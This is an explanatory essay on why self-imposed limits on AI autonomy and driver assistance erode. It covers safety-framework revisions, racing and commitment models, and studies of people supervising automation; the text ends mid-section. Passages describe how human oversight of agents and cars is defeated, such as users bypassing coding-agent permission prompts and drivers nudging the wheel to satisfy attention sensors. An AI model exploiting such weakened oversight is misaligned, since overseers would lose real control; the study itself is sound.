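# Why self-imposed limits on AI autonomy erode and what makes some hold

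## What counts as a self-imposed limit and how one is loosened

Companies that build AI systems and automated vehicles often set limits on what their products may do without a person's involvement. For example, a carmaker tells drivers to keep watching the road, or an AI developer promises to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready. Many of these limits have since changed. A recent example is Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's computer. In March 2026, it asked by default for the user's approval before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, where a model instead of the user approves or blocks each action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*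 (2026).

A self-imposed limit is a restriction on a product's autonomy or use that its maker declared without a legal duty to do so. Anthropic's old default of asking before every command was one, because no law required it. Loosening is a neutral term for any change that lets the system do more, or lets people watch it less, than the declared limit allowed. Some loosening is sensible, since makers often set limits before they know much about the product. Erosion is loosening that comes from pressure, without evidence that the risk the limit addressed has fallen. Revision is loosening that evidence justifies, because the limit was mistaken, had become unnecessary or was replaced by something at least as protective.

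A maker can also limit itself with a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that penalizes breaking a promise, makes the breach visible or prevents it. The term comes from research on individuals. In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson define it as any arrangement a person enters to make it easier to carry out his or her own plans, and they call a commitment "soft" when breaking it has only psychological consequences. A company's published pledge with no penalty attached is close to a soft commitment, although breaking it can also damage the company's reputation. A contract with damages is a harder commitment, as is car software that stops assisting when the driver looks away.

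### Autonomy and the human role

Autonomy here means what a system does without human approval or supervision, and capability means how well it performs. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. In their account, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while a simple program that runs calculations all day in the background has high autonomy. If they are right, removing human approval is a decision that better models do not by themselves force a company to make.

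*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, lists measures of autonomy based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role. The user's role is the most useful for studying limits, because makers usually phrase a limit as something a person must do, such as approve or supervise. Feng and colleagues name five user roles, in order of the agent's increasing autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

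The standard terms for automated driving come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises the whole time, which NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarizes as "You Drive, You Monitor". At Level 3 the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver must be available to take over on request. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association, gives the example of features that work only in congested highway traffic, and says the driver doesn't have to watch the road while such a feature is on. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 therefore shifts the job of watching the road from the driver to the car.

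SAE International assigns a level according to the role that the design gives the driver, regardless of what the driver does. Someone who ignores the road while using a driver-assistance feature still has the role of driver. A carmaker could therefore weaken its driver monitoring (the sensors and alerts that check whether the driver is supervising) and the car would stay at Level 2. This makes the declared level a poor guide to how much the car is doing unsupervised at any given time.

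### Coding agents and safety frameworks

An AI agent is software built around one or more AI models that acts in some environment, for instance by running commands or browsing the web. A permission prompt is its request for the user's approval before it takes an action. Claude Code also has a setting that skips the prompts, called "dangerously-skip-permissions", which Anthropic advises against using outside isolated environments. Even when prompts stay on, users can stop supervising the agent and approve its requests automatically. Feng and colleagues list as an open problem how to keep an approving user from "meaningless rubber stamping". One likely cause is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning or request after seeing it repeatedly.

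AI developers state their broadest limits in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link levels of AI capability to required safeguards. If tests show that a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must have a specified protection in place. Some frameworks add a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deploying models if the safeguards are not ready. Companies began to publish these documents in September 2023, and sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Twelve companies have published one.

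The law now partly covers these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two regimes. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that calls for a framework. In both places the company still writes most of the content, so a specific promise inside a framework remains self-imposed even where having a framework is compulsory. These promises often commit companies to little, and it is hard to tell when a company has broken a vague one. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score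 was 18%.

### How limits loosen

Makers loosen limits in at least five ways, and users supply a sixth.

- The maker deletes the text. In version 3.0 of its framework Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, as Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found by comparing successive versions of these documents. Google's removal of its pledge not to build AI for weapons belongs here too.
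- The maker redefines a threshold. Google DeepMind had set one of its danger levels at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version kept "substantially accelerating" and replaced the figure and the years with "historical rates".
- The maker adds an exception. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. A term of this kind is an escape clause.
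- The maker changes a default. Claude Code users can still choose to approve each action themselves, but someone who never opens the settings no longer does.
- The maker stops enforcing the limit. In August 2025 xAI ruled out deploying any model that gave dishonest answers more than half the time on a test called MASK, and a week later it released one that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.
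- Users work around it. Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Some cases fit more than one of these categories. xAI's defense was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, so that case could also be called an unwritten exception. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' policies, distinguishes ignoring a rule from evading it. Her example of evasion is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model "High" in cybersecurity, which on Gallagher's reading required safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims of its own. The company replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work alone over long periods. Two outside commentators read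 the text and found no ambiguity. Either way, OpenAI's practice changed without a change to the wording, so the case counts as lapsed enforcement. No independent body existed to settle the dispute before the release.

Small edits can matter as much as deletions. Zhu counts a change to a commitment as material if it alters the scope, the threshold, who acts, how binding the commitment is, what the company discloses or what consequence follows. He also ranks verbs by strength, from "must" and "will" through "aim to" and "may" down to "recommend". By that ranking, a company that changes "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary" has loosened its limit, though a casual reader would probably not notice the difference.

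### Telling erosion from revision

Four questions help tell the two apart: whether there was new evidence about the risk, whether the maker published that evidence before the change, whether an equal safeguard replaced the old one, and who gained from the change.

The evidence for loosening a limit has to concern the risk itself. A rival's release of an unsafe model is evidence about the market, and if anything it suggests that the danger has grown. A company that relaxes its own safeguards in response is therefore eroding them, even if it said years earlier that it might do so. One serious reply is that restraint by one company achieves nothing when the others carry on, so the limit was a mistake from the start. That argument could support a revision, but the company would need to show that its limit made little difference to the risk, not just that the limit was expensive.

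Timing matters because outsiders can contest evidence published before a decision, whereas a company can tailor a later explanation to a decision it has already made. California gives the company thirty days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification. The EU code asks for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Neither regime requires a list of every altered commitment. Zhu found that in the eight revisions for which the company had published some account short of a full markup, readers of that account could not have identified 64% of the material changes. The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the general topic counts as disclosure. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily distinguish adaptation from weakening.

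A replacement safeguard can differ from the old one as long as it protects at least as well. Whether it does is usually an empirical question, which the maker is best placed to test but also has the most reason to get wrong. This is why it matters who gained from the loosening. Nearly every loosening helps the maker in some way, so a gain proves little by itself, but it should raise the standard of proof when the maker also produced the evidence.

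Meta's change to its framework is hard to classify. The earlier version ruled out releasing a model that tests had rated "high" risk. The newer one allows release if Meta has strong additional evidence that its protections withstand attack and bring the risk down to moderate. Meta disclosed the change in a changelog line that gives the old and new rules but no finding about the risk. There is a substitute safeguard, but Meta judges whether it is good enough and gains the freedom to release. This looks closer to erosion, though a reader who trusts the company's testing could reasonably call it a revision. The Claude Code change is easier to call a revision because Anthropic published test results a week beforehand and replaced the prompts with an automated check, although it had run or commissioned those tests itself.

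### Why the cases give no failure rate

The percentage of promises broken in a collection of known cases would depend mostly on how those cases came to anyone's attention. Müller (2020) examined over 430,000 statements about election pledges in 22 newspapers from four countries. The papers covered broken promises 2 to 2.5 times as often as fulfilled ones, although earlier research had generally found that parties keep a large share of their pledges. A list of AI companies' reversals drawn from the press probably has the same slant, because reporters have little reason to write about a developer that keeps a limit for another year.

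Press coverage can also miss broken promises. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang followed 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets for 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets and another 320 stopped reporting, so the researchers could find no outcome for them. The media covered three of the 88 misses and none of the 320 companies that stopped reporting. Press reports may well undercount corporate promises that lapse without an announcement, as well as those that companies keep. Nobody knows which omission is larger for limits on AI.

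It is better to start from a full list of promises and check each one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they made in 2023. The average score was 53% overall but 17% on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), where 11 companies scored zero. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it kept its security arrangements private.

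Zhu also started from the promises, tracing twelve revisions by seven companies. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230, or 75%, became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. His tables list 536 commitments in the earlier versions, including those that did not change, so about 43% of the total were loosened. The same revisions added 173 new commitments. Zhu coded the changes with help from Anthropic's Claude models and without a second human coder, although repeated runs mostly agreed on the direction of change. He compared only the wording, and he gave Microsoft's move from reviewing its framework every six months to every twelve the same weight as Anthropic's removal of a promise to pause training.

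## Theories of why sincere promises are dropped and what could bind them

Zhu's count shows that companies mostly weakened the commitments they changed, but it doesn't show why. A dropped promise is harder to explain when the company meant it. Economists, safety scientists and AI researchers have proposed several explanations, most of them developed for governments, ships and spacecraft. These explanations predict that limits will loosen at different times, so the timing of a change is some evidence of its cause.

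### Time inconsistency

A government can want to break a promise even if its goals stay the same and it has learned nothing new. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates this with a flood plain. Suppose society is best off if nobody builds there, but once houses exist, it is worth paying for dams to protect them. The government can announce that it will never build the dams. People who understand its goals build houses anyway, because they expect it to build the dams once the houses exist, and it does. Patents create the same problem. The promise of a monopoly encourages people to invent, but once the invention exists, society would gain from cancelling the patent and letting everyone copy it.

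The paper reduces the problem to two periods. People choose an action x₁ in the first period, partly according to the policy π₂ they expect in the second, when they choose x₂. Social welfare, S, depends on all of these. A government that plans ahead counts the effect of its later policy on people's earlier choices:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

A government that waits until the second period leaves this term out, since x₁ has already happened. The two plans agree only if the term is zero, either because people did not act on the expected policy or because their actions made no difference to welfare. The freedom to do what looks best at the time is enough for policy to go wrong, even if policymakers are not "stupid or evil", as Kydland and Prescott put it.

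For an AI company, the people who act first are its employees, customers and regulators. A pledge to hold back dangerous models may persuade cautious researchers to join, or lawmakers to wait. Once they have done so, the company has gained much of the pledge's benefit, and what remains is mostly the burden of keeping it. The theory predicts that the company will loosen the limit when it first becomes burdensome, whether or not anyone has learned more about the risk. The theory doesn't fit exactly, because researchers can resign and lawmakers can still legislate, so the company loses something by breaking its pledge. Kydland and Prescott also assume that people broadly foresee what the government will do. If people foresaw a company's actions as well, few would believe a bare pledge in the first place.

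### Competitive racing

A company with no rivals could still face that problem, but racing can also undo a limit that every competitor would like to keep. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

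When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. The cut also adds danger in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ/(en) is above 1. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the probability of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity reduces that probability to zero, while keeping it at the maximum and having five teams raises it to 80%.

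In this model, letting the two bitter rivals see each other's capability raises the probability of disaster from one half to two-thirds, because the leader cuts safety when the runner-up is close. The harmful information is about who is ahead, so this result doesn't count against openness about conduct. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that such openness builds the trust that cooperation requires. An auditor could report whether a company kept its limit without revealing how capable its unreleased models are.

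Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others, until no team gains by cutting further. If racing explains why limits erode, we would expect companies to loosen theirs soon after a close rival advances or loosens its own. A company that does so may still say, truthfully, that it thinks the limit was right.

The racing argument depends on there being an advantage to arriving first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants sometimes do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and see how the market develops. Drug companies also value speed but don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make safety failures expensive for the company responsible. If so, racing better explains why companies drop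 limits when neither law nor customers support them.

### Two firms and one limit

A small game shows how large a penalty would have to be. Two firms, A and B, have each declared the same limit. The numbers are illustrative, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B keeps the limit | B loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **A loosens it** | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

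If firm B keeps the limit, firm A gets 12 by loosening it and 10 by keeping it. If B loosens, A gets 6 by loosening and 4 by keeping the limit. A does better by loosening whatever B does, so loosening is its dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both firms loosen and get 6, although each would get 10 if both kept the limit.

More trust between the firms would not help here. In the framework of Askell and colleagues, a firm weighs its options by the probability p that the other firm will cooperate, which here means keeping its own limit. Keeping the limit is worth 10p + 4(1 − p) and loosening it is worth 12p + 6(1 − p), so loosening is better by 2 whatever the value of p. Trust would matter if the payoffs were different. For example, if mutual restraint were worth 13 instead of 10, perhaps because customers paid more for safer products, a firm would do better to keep its limit whenever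 it thought the other was more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

A penalty can also reverse the result. If a firm that loosens must pay F, it gets 12 − F or 6 − F, and keeping the limit is better in both cases once F exceeds 2. If inspectors catch only one breach in four, the expected penalty is F/4, so F must exceed 8. If they catch one in ten, F must exceed 20, but no firm in this game earns more than 12. Beyond some point a larger fine cannot make up for poor detection, because the firm could not pay it. Real fines may be too low to deter a breach even when firms could pay more. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is small compared with what a leading developer could hope to earn from an early release.

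Suppose that only A binds itself, and that it cannot loosen its limit later. B gets 10 if it keeps the limit and 12 if it loosens, so it loosens, and A gets 4. If neither firm were bound, both would loosen and A would get 6. A therefore has reason to refuse the bond even if it sincerely favors the limit. Anthropic made a similar collective-action argument when it gave up its promise to pause.

A conditional commitment avoids this problem. If A commits to keep the limit for as long as B does, and B knows it, B must choose between 10 and 6, so B keeps the limit too. This is the best argument for an escape clause. It works only if A can detect a breach and respond before B has gained much from it, and if something holds A to its commitment, since a firm free to loosen at will would still prefer 12 to 10. An escape clause is weaker when the company itself decides whether a rival has loosened,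 because one mistaken or self-serving judgment can leave both firms with 6.

Repetition also helps firms keep the limit. Suppose each firm keeps it until the other loosens, and after that never trusts the other again. A firm that loosens then gains an extra 2 once and loses 4 in every later round. Loosening leaves it no better off if it gives each round at least a third of the weight of the round before. But a company that thinks one breakthrough will settle the race expects few later rounds, so it has less reason to keep the limit. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about very rapid progress, which they think would make development more like a game played once.

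### Organizational drift

Limits can also give way without anyone deciding to drop them. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers press for efficiency and staff look for easier methods, and both pressures push work toward the safety boundary. People find the shortcuts because they constantly try small variations. A safety campaign counters these pressures only while it lasts.

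Backup protections can hide this movement. When several safeguards cover the same hazard, dropping one has no visible effect, and people conclude that dropping it was harmless. One person's shortcut may rely on a safeguard that another department has already dropped. Rasmussen finds this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. Decisions about the ship's design, loads, schedule and docking procedure each made sense locally, but the people making them could not easily see the combined danger. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a simulation study, reproduced the drift he described. This shows that his account is coherent, but not how often real organizations behave this way.

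The best-known case of drift comes from NASA. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because rubber O-ring seals in a booster rocket had failed. A presidential commission concluded that managers had broken safety rules to stay on schedule. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts how Vaughan first studied the accident as a case of misconduct and gave up that hypothesis in her thirteenth month. The actions she had mistaken for violations followed NASA's own procedures. In 1985, for example, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters and then waived it before each later flight. Commission members thought a manager had ignored the constraint, but within NASA a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done an extra review and allowed an exception.

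Vaughan found the same sequence repeating over the boosters' history. Engineers discovered damage to the seals after a flight and treated it as a sign of danger, then analyzed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical standard, and the next successful flight turned that standard into a precedent, so managers and engineers, largely in agreement, came to accept more and more erosion. She calls this the normalization of deviance. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) applies the concept to the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam struck its wing. Foam had hit the shuttle on every mission, and the program's manager explained, "We were comfortable with it."

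NASA had reviewers whose job was to catch such problems, but by the time an engineering assessment reached the top level of review, thick packages of charts and day-long arguments had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. Outside safety regulators inspected infrequently and depended on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious. An external audit of an AI company could fail the same way if the auditors see only what the company chooses to flag.

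If limits erode through drift, we should expect a series of small relaxations, each easy to defend by comparison with the last, while nothing goes visibly wrong. This can happen even if no rival relaxes its limits first. The warnings at NASA also lost force as they became routine, much as a person habituates to a repeated signal. But Rasmussen and Vaughan both started with disasters and traced their causes, so we can't tell from their cases how many organizations under similar pressure keep their limits.

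### Learning

NASA's engineers believed they were learning. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they sealed the joints with heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. A sensible company might treat a limit it had originally guessed at in much the same way.

The most favorable explanation for loosening limits is that a company has learned more about the risks. Askell and colleagues describe the ability to measure an AI system's likely harms as extremely limited. A company that knows so little has reason to start cautiously and relax its limits as results come in. If it kept all of its early guesses, it would be ignoring evidence.

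A record of uneventful use is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Before Challenger's last launch, shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the true chance of disaster had been 12% per flight, a run of 24 successes would still have happened about one time in twenty, so the record was compatible with a very dangerous vehicle. Engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against launching below 53°F, but they lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. A careful learner would have wanted evidence that the launch was safe, but the engineers in effect had to prove that it was dangerous.

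If companies change their limits because they have learned more, the changes should follow tests that could have revealed the failure the limit guards against. Some changes should also tighten limits, because some early guesses will have been too lax. But a company that deliberately started with a wide margin would mostly loosen its limits, so the direction of the changes is weak evidence by itself. A company provides stronger evidence of learning if it said beforehand which results would lead it to tighten the limit.

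### Three ways to bind a promise

A company that expects pressure to break a promise can prepare by raising the penalty for breaking it, removing the option to break it or giving the decision to someone else. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to back down, since the other side must then adjust. The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of binding oneself. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering toward them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. The ropes removed his option to steer, and the crew, with wax in their ears, made the decisions until the danger had passed.

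Penalties are the usual way to raise the cost. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) uses the word "hostage" for something valuable that one party puts at risk to reassure another. It distinguishes commitments, which both sides make to safeguard a relationship, from threats, which one side makes to get ahead of a rival. Two AI developers could each deposit money with a third party, which would pay it to the other if the depositor loosened a shared limit. With a deposit of 3 in the game above, a firm that loosens alone gets 9 instead of 12, and the firm that kept the limit gets 7 instead of 4. Each firm then does better by keeping the limit, whatever the other does. A deposit can also reveal intentions, because a firm that plans to loosen the limit expects to lose its money.

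A deposit works only if someone is willing to collect it. In its notes on Williamson's article, the study wiki edegan.com rejects the hostage argument because the holder will keep the hostage if it gains by doing so when the time comes, and if it gains by handing the hostage back, the threat was empty. This dismissal seems too quick, since the parties can choose a holder who wants the money or make the payment automatic. But it is a fair warning about penalties that depend on a customer or regulator who would rather avoid conflict with the company.

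Removing the option means making a change impossible, or at least slow. Kydland and Prescott recommend rules simple enough that a deviation is obvious, with procedures that make them hard to change except in emergencies. For instance, they suggest that Congress could legislate economic rules that take effect only after two years. Such a delay helps with time inconsistency because it gives people who relied on the old rule time to respond before it lapses. California's thirty-day deadline for AI developers doesn't provide that time, because the thirty days start after the change. Blocking an option outright also reduces the need to detect and punish breaches. But a company that wrote a restriction into its own software can usually remove it.

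Giving the decision to someone else is an old way to make a promise believable. Medieval rulers wanted foreign merchants to come and trade, but the merchants had reason to fear for their goods once they arrived. Rulers therefore encouraged the merchants to form guilds with specific rights and an effective organization, which made the promise of safety credible, according to adambrown.info's notes on Greif, Milgrom and Weingast. Trade grew after the guilds formed, which counts against the rival theory that they were simply cartels. But guilds that outlived their purpose often began to seek privileges for themselves, so an outside body with power over an AI company's releases would need limits too.

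Such a body also needs some means of enforcement. Askell and colleagues compare the chemical industry's self-regulation program, Responsible Care, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects US nuclear plants. The institute has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose sanctions. Competition law also constrains any scheme that rival firms run together. Askell and colleagues answer that firms can agree to maintain a level of safety and still compete on research and products, but they would have to design the agreement with antitrust law in mind.

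### When binding is a mistake

A device strong enough to keep a good limit in place will also keep a bad one. Kydland and Prescott favored steady growth in the money supply, at least until economists understood the business cycle better. The economics blog Uneasy Money describes the drawback of one such rule, Milton Friedman's proposal that the money supply grow at a fixed rate. People sometimes want to hold more cash than the rule provides and sometimes less, so the rule itself keeps disturbing the economy.

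The game above roughly illustrates the trade-off. Suppose there is a chance m that the limit is mistaken, in which case both firms would get 10 by loosening it and only 6 by keeping it. Two firms bound to the limit expect 10(1 − m) + 6m each. Two unbound firms loosen either way and expect 6(1 − m) + 10m each, so binding is better when m is below one half. A competent referee who could tell whether the limit was mistaken would secure 10 for each firm in both cases, which is the main advantage of giving the decision to someone else instead of removing the option. In practice, the losses from wrongly keeping and wrongly loosening a limit are unlikely to be equal. If loosening a sound limit could cause irreversible harm, it would make sense to accept a good deal of needless restriction.

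An excessive limit may not even hold. Rasmussen warns that overly wide safety margins tend to deteriorate unpredictably under pressure, and he prefers to make the real boundary visible and teach people to work near it. This is easier with a ship, because engineers can calculate when it will capsize, than with an AI system whose dangerous capabilities are still uncertain.

Elster himself came to doubt that the story of Ulysses applies to groups. He had once treated constitutions as a society's way of binding itself, but later argued that they often serve to bind other people. A majority may restrict its opponents or successors and describe this as self-restraint. There may also be no one outside the group to enforce a rule, and the group can often repeal it. Similarly, the founders and safety staff who write an AI company's limit may not be the executives and investors it later constrains.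 If these successors drop the limit, they may be rejecting a policy they never chose, and they may sometimes be right. The better argument for holding them to it is that people outside the company relied on the promise or would suffer if it were broken.

The four explanations can operate together, since a company may drift while it races. They still point to different evidence and different remedies.

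| Explanation | When limits loosen | What should hold them |
|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | When a promise that others have already relied on becomes costly | Delays before changes take effect, deposits, or an outside decision-maker. These can work for one company alone |
| Competitive racing | Soon after a close rival advances or loosens its own limit | Penalties or laws that cover all close rivals, with reliable detection. A one-sided bond is likely to fail or never be signed |
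| Organizational drift | In small steps during long periods without an accident | Fixed thresholds and outside reviewers who see the original records. Penalties do little when nobody thinks they are breaking a rule |
| Learning | After relevant test results, with some limits becoming stricter | Scheduled reviews with standards of evidence set in advance. Rigid bonds do harm |

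## Experiments and field studies of people asked to supervise automation

Those four explanations concern companies that change their own limits, but a limit that depends on a person's attention can weaken even if the company doesn't change it. Safeguards protect less if a driver learns how to silence the car's reminders to hold the wheel, or a programmer clicks "approve" without reading the commands a coding agent asks to run. Researchers have measured this kind of decline in people responding to computer warnings, using driver-assistance systems and, most recently, supervising AI agents.

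### Why people stop noticing warnings

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain habituation with a theory from neuroscience in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). When someone first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it and automatically compares later warnings with that model. If they look alike, the brain suppresses its response and relies on the memory. Someone who has habituated is therefore reacting to an old warning, without having decided that the new one is harmless. Attention partly recovers after a break, and also recovers if the warning looks different.

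The decline can begin almost at once. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a brain-imaging study in which activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. Vance and colleagues extended this work to a five-day week, showing people 260 warnings a day. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Few people see that many browser warnings, but Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts.

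Vance and colleagues then tested whether fading attention changes behavior. For three weeks, 102 students installed apps on their own Android phones from a store they believed was unconnected to the researchers. A warning listed each app's permissions, and the students had passed a quiz on the four they had to refuse, such as permission to delete their photos. They saw about five warnings per weekday. At first they rejected 87% of the apps that listed a forbidden permission, and by the end 64%. The rate fell more slowly among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

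Habituation may explain only part of the decline. The researchers had checked that the apps were safe, so students may have reasonably concluded from experience that the forbidden permissions did no harm. But both groups had the same chance to learn this, so such learning doesn't explain why varying the warnings helped.

Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings*, a report of three experiments, found that people used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings, and that making the warnings look or work differently reduces the effect. In *Trained to accept?*, an experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, the more a consent request resembled a software license agreement, the more likely people were to accept it blindly. This is a problem for coding agents, whose dangerous requests usually arrive in the same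 format as their harmless ones.

Still, people heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings. When the warning was that the browser could not verify a website's identity, they clicked through 33% of the time in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, whereas a harmless but badly configured website could easily trigger an identity warning. Firefox also required three clicks to get past an identity warning and remembered the choice by default, while Chrome required one click and repeated the warning on every visit.

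Akhawe and Felt could not isolate which of these differences mattered most. They found that users paid less attention where warnings were more frequent, and they found some evidence that technically skilled users ignored warnings more often. An agent's permission prompts seem prone to being ignored because they are frequent, mostly concern harmless commands, and are often shown to programmers.

### A month with driver assistance

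A car's attention reminder is harder to dismiss than a browser warning because it escalates until the driver responds. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examined how people adapt to such a system. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the drivers were supposed to supervise throughout, with their hands on the wheel.

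At the time, Autopilot checked attention through sensors that detected turning force on the wheel, and it did not use the car's driver-facing camera to do so. If the sensors detected no force, the car flashed a blue light and displayed a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, it added short tones, then a continuous tone. Finally, it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot's steering for the rest of the trip.

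The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, 98% of which ended at the first, silent stage. The researchers' estimates for the first and last weeks differ.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Length of a first-stage alert | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |

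First-stage alerts became 26% more common, and escalations became 64% less common. Drivers ended the alerts sooner, but those who had both hands off the wheel took just as long to put one back. They could also stop an alert without putting a hand back, by turning a dial on the wheel or nudging the wheel with a knee. From ten seconds before an alert to ten seconds after it, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and last weeks. The shares of time spent looking away from the road and on activities unrelated to driving each rose by about 9 points. By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended.

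The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and what would satisfy the sensor. This differs from habituation, because they still noticed the alerts. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do "exactly" that. The requirement to supervise stayed the same throughout the month, but the drivers got better at passing the car's test for supervision without supervising.

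The effect on safety is less clear because the study did not measure crash risk. Long lapses of attention are more dangerous than short ones, so a driver who replaces a few long lapses with many short ones could be safer or less safe. The study also had no comparison group, and the drivers were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. The researchers analyzed behavior only around alerts, so distraction may not have increased over whole trips. They also lacked usable eye-glance data for about a third of the first-stage alerts.

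The evidence on lockouts is even thinner. Of the 16 lockouts, nine happened in the first week and one in the fourth, which suggests that losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip discourages misuse, but one driver accounted for 12 of them. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video of the driver's hands, the driver was already touching the wheel when the alerts began, so a lockout did not always mean that the driver had let go.

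*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a second study by the two institutions, tested more directly whether distraction grows. It analyzed video of 29 people who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system is also Level 2. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into groups A, B and C, who drove before, between and after the updates. The table gives the percentage of highway driving time that drivers spent doing something else with their eyes and hands, such as eating or using a phone.

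| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Unassisted, weeks 1–2 | Unassisted, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

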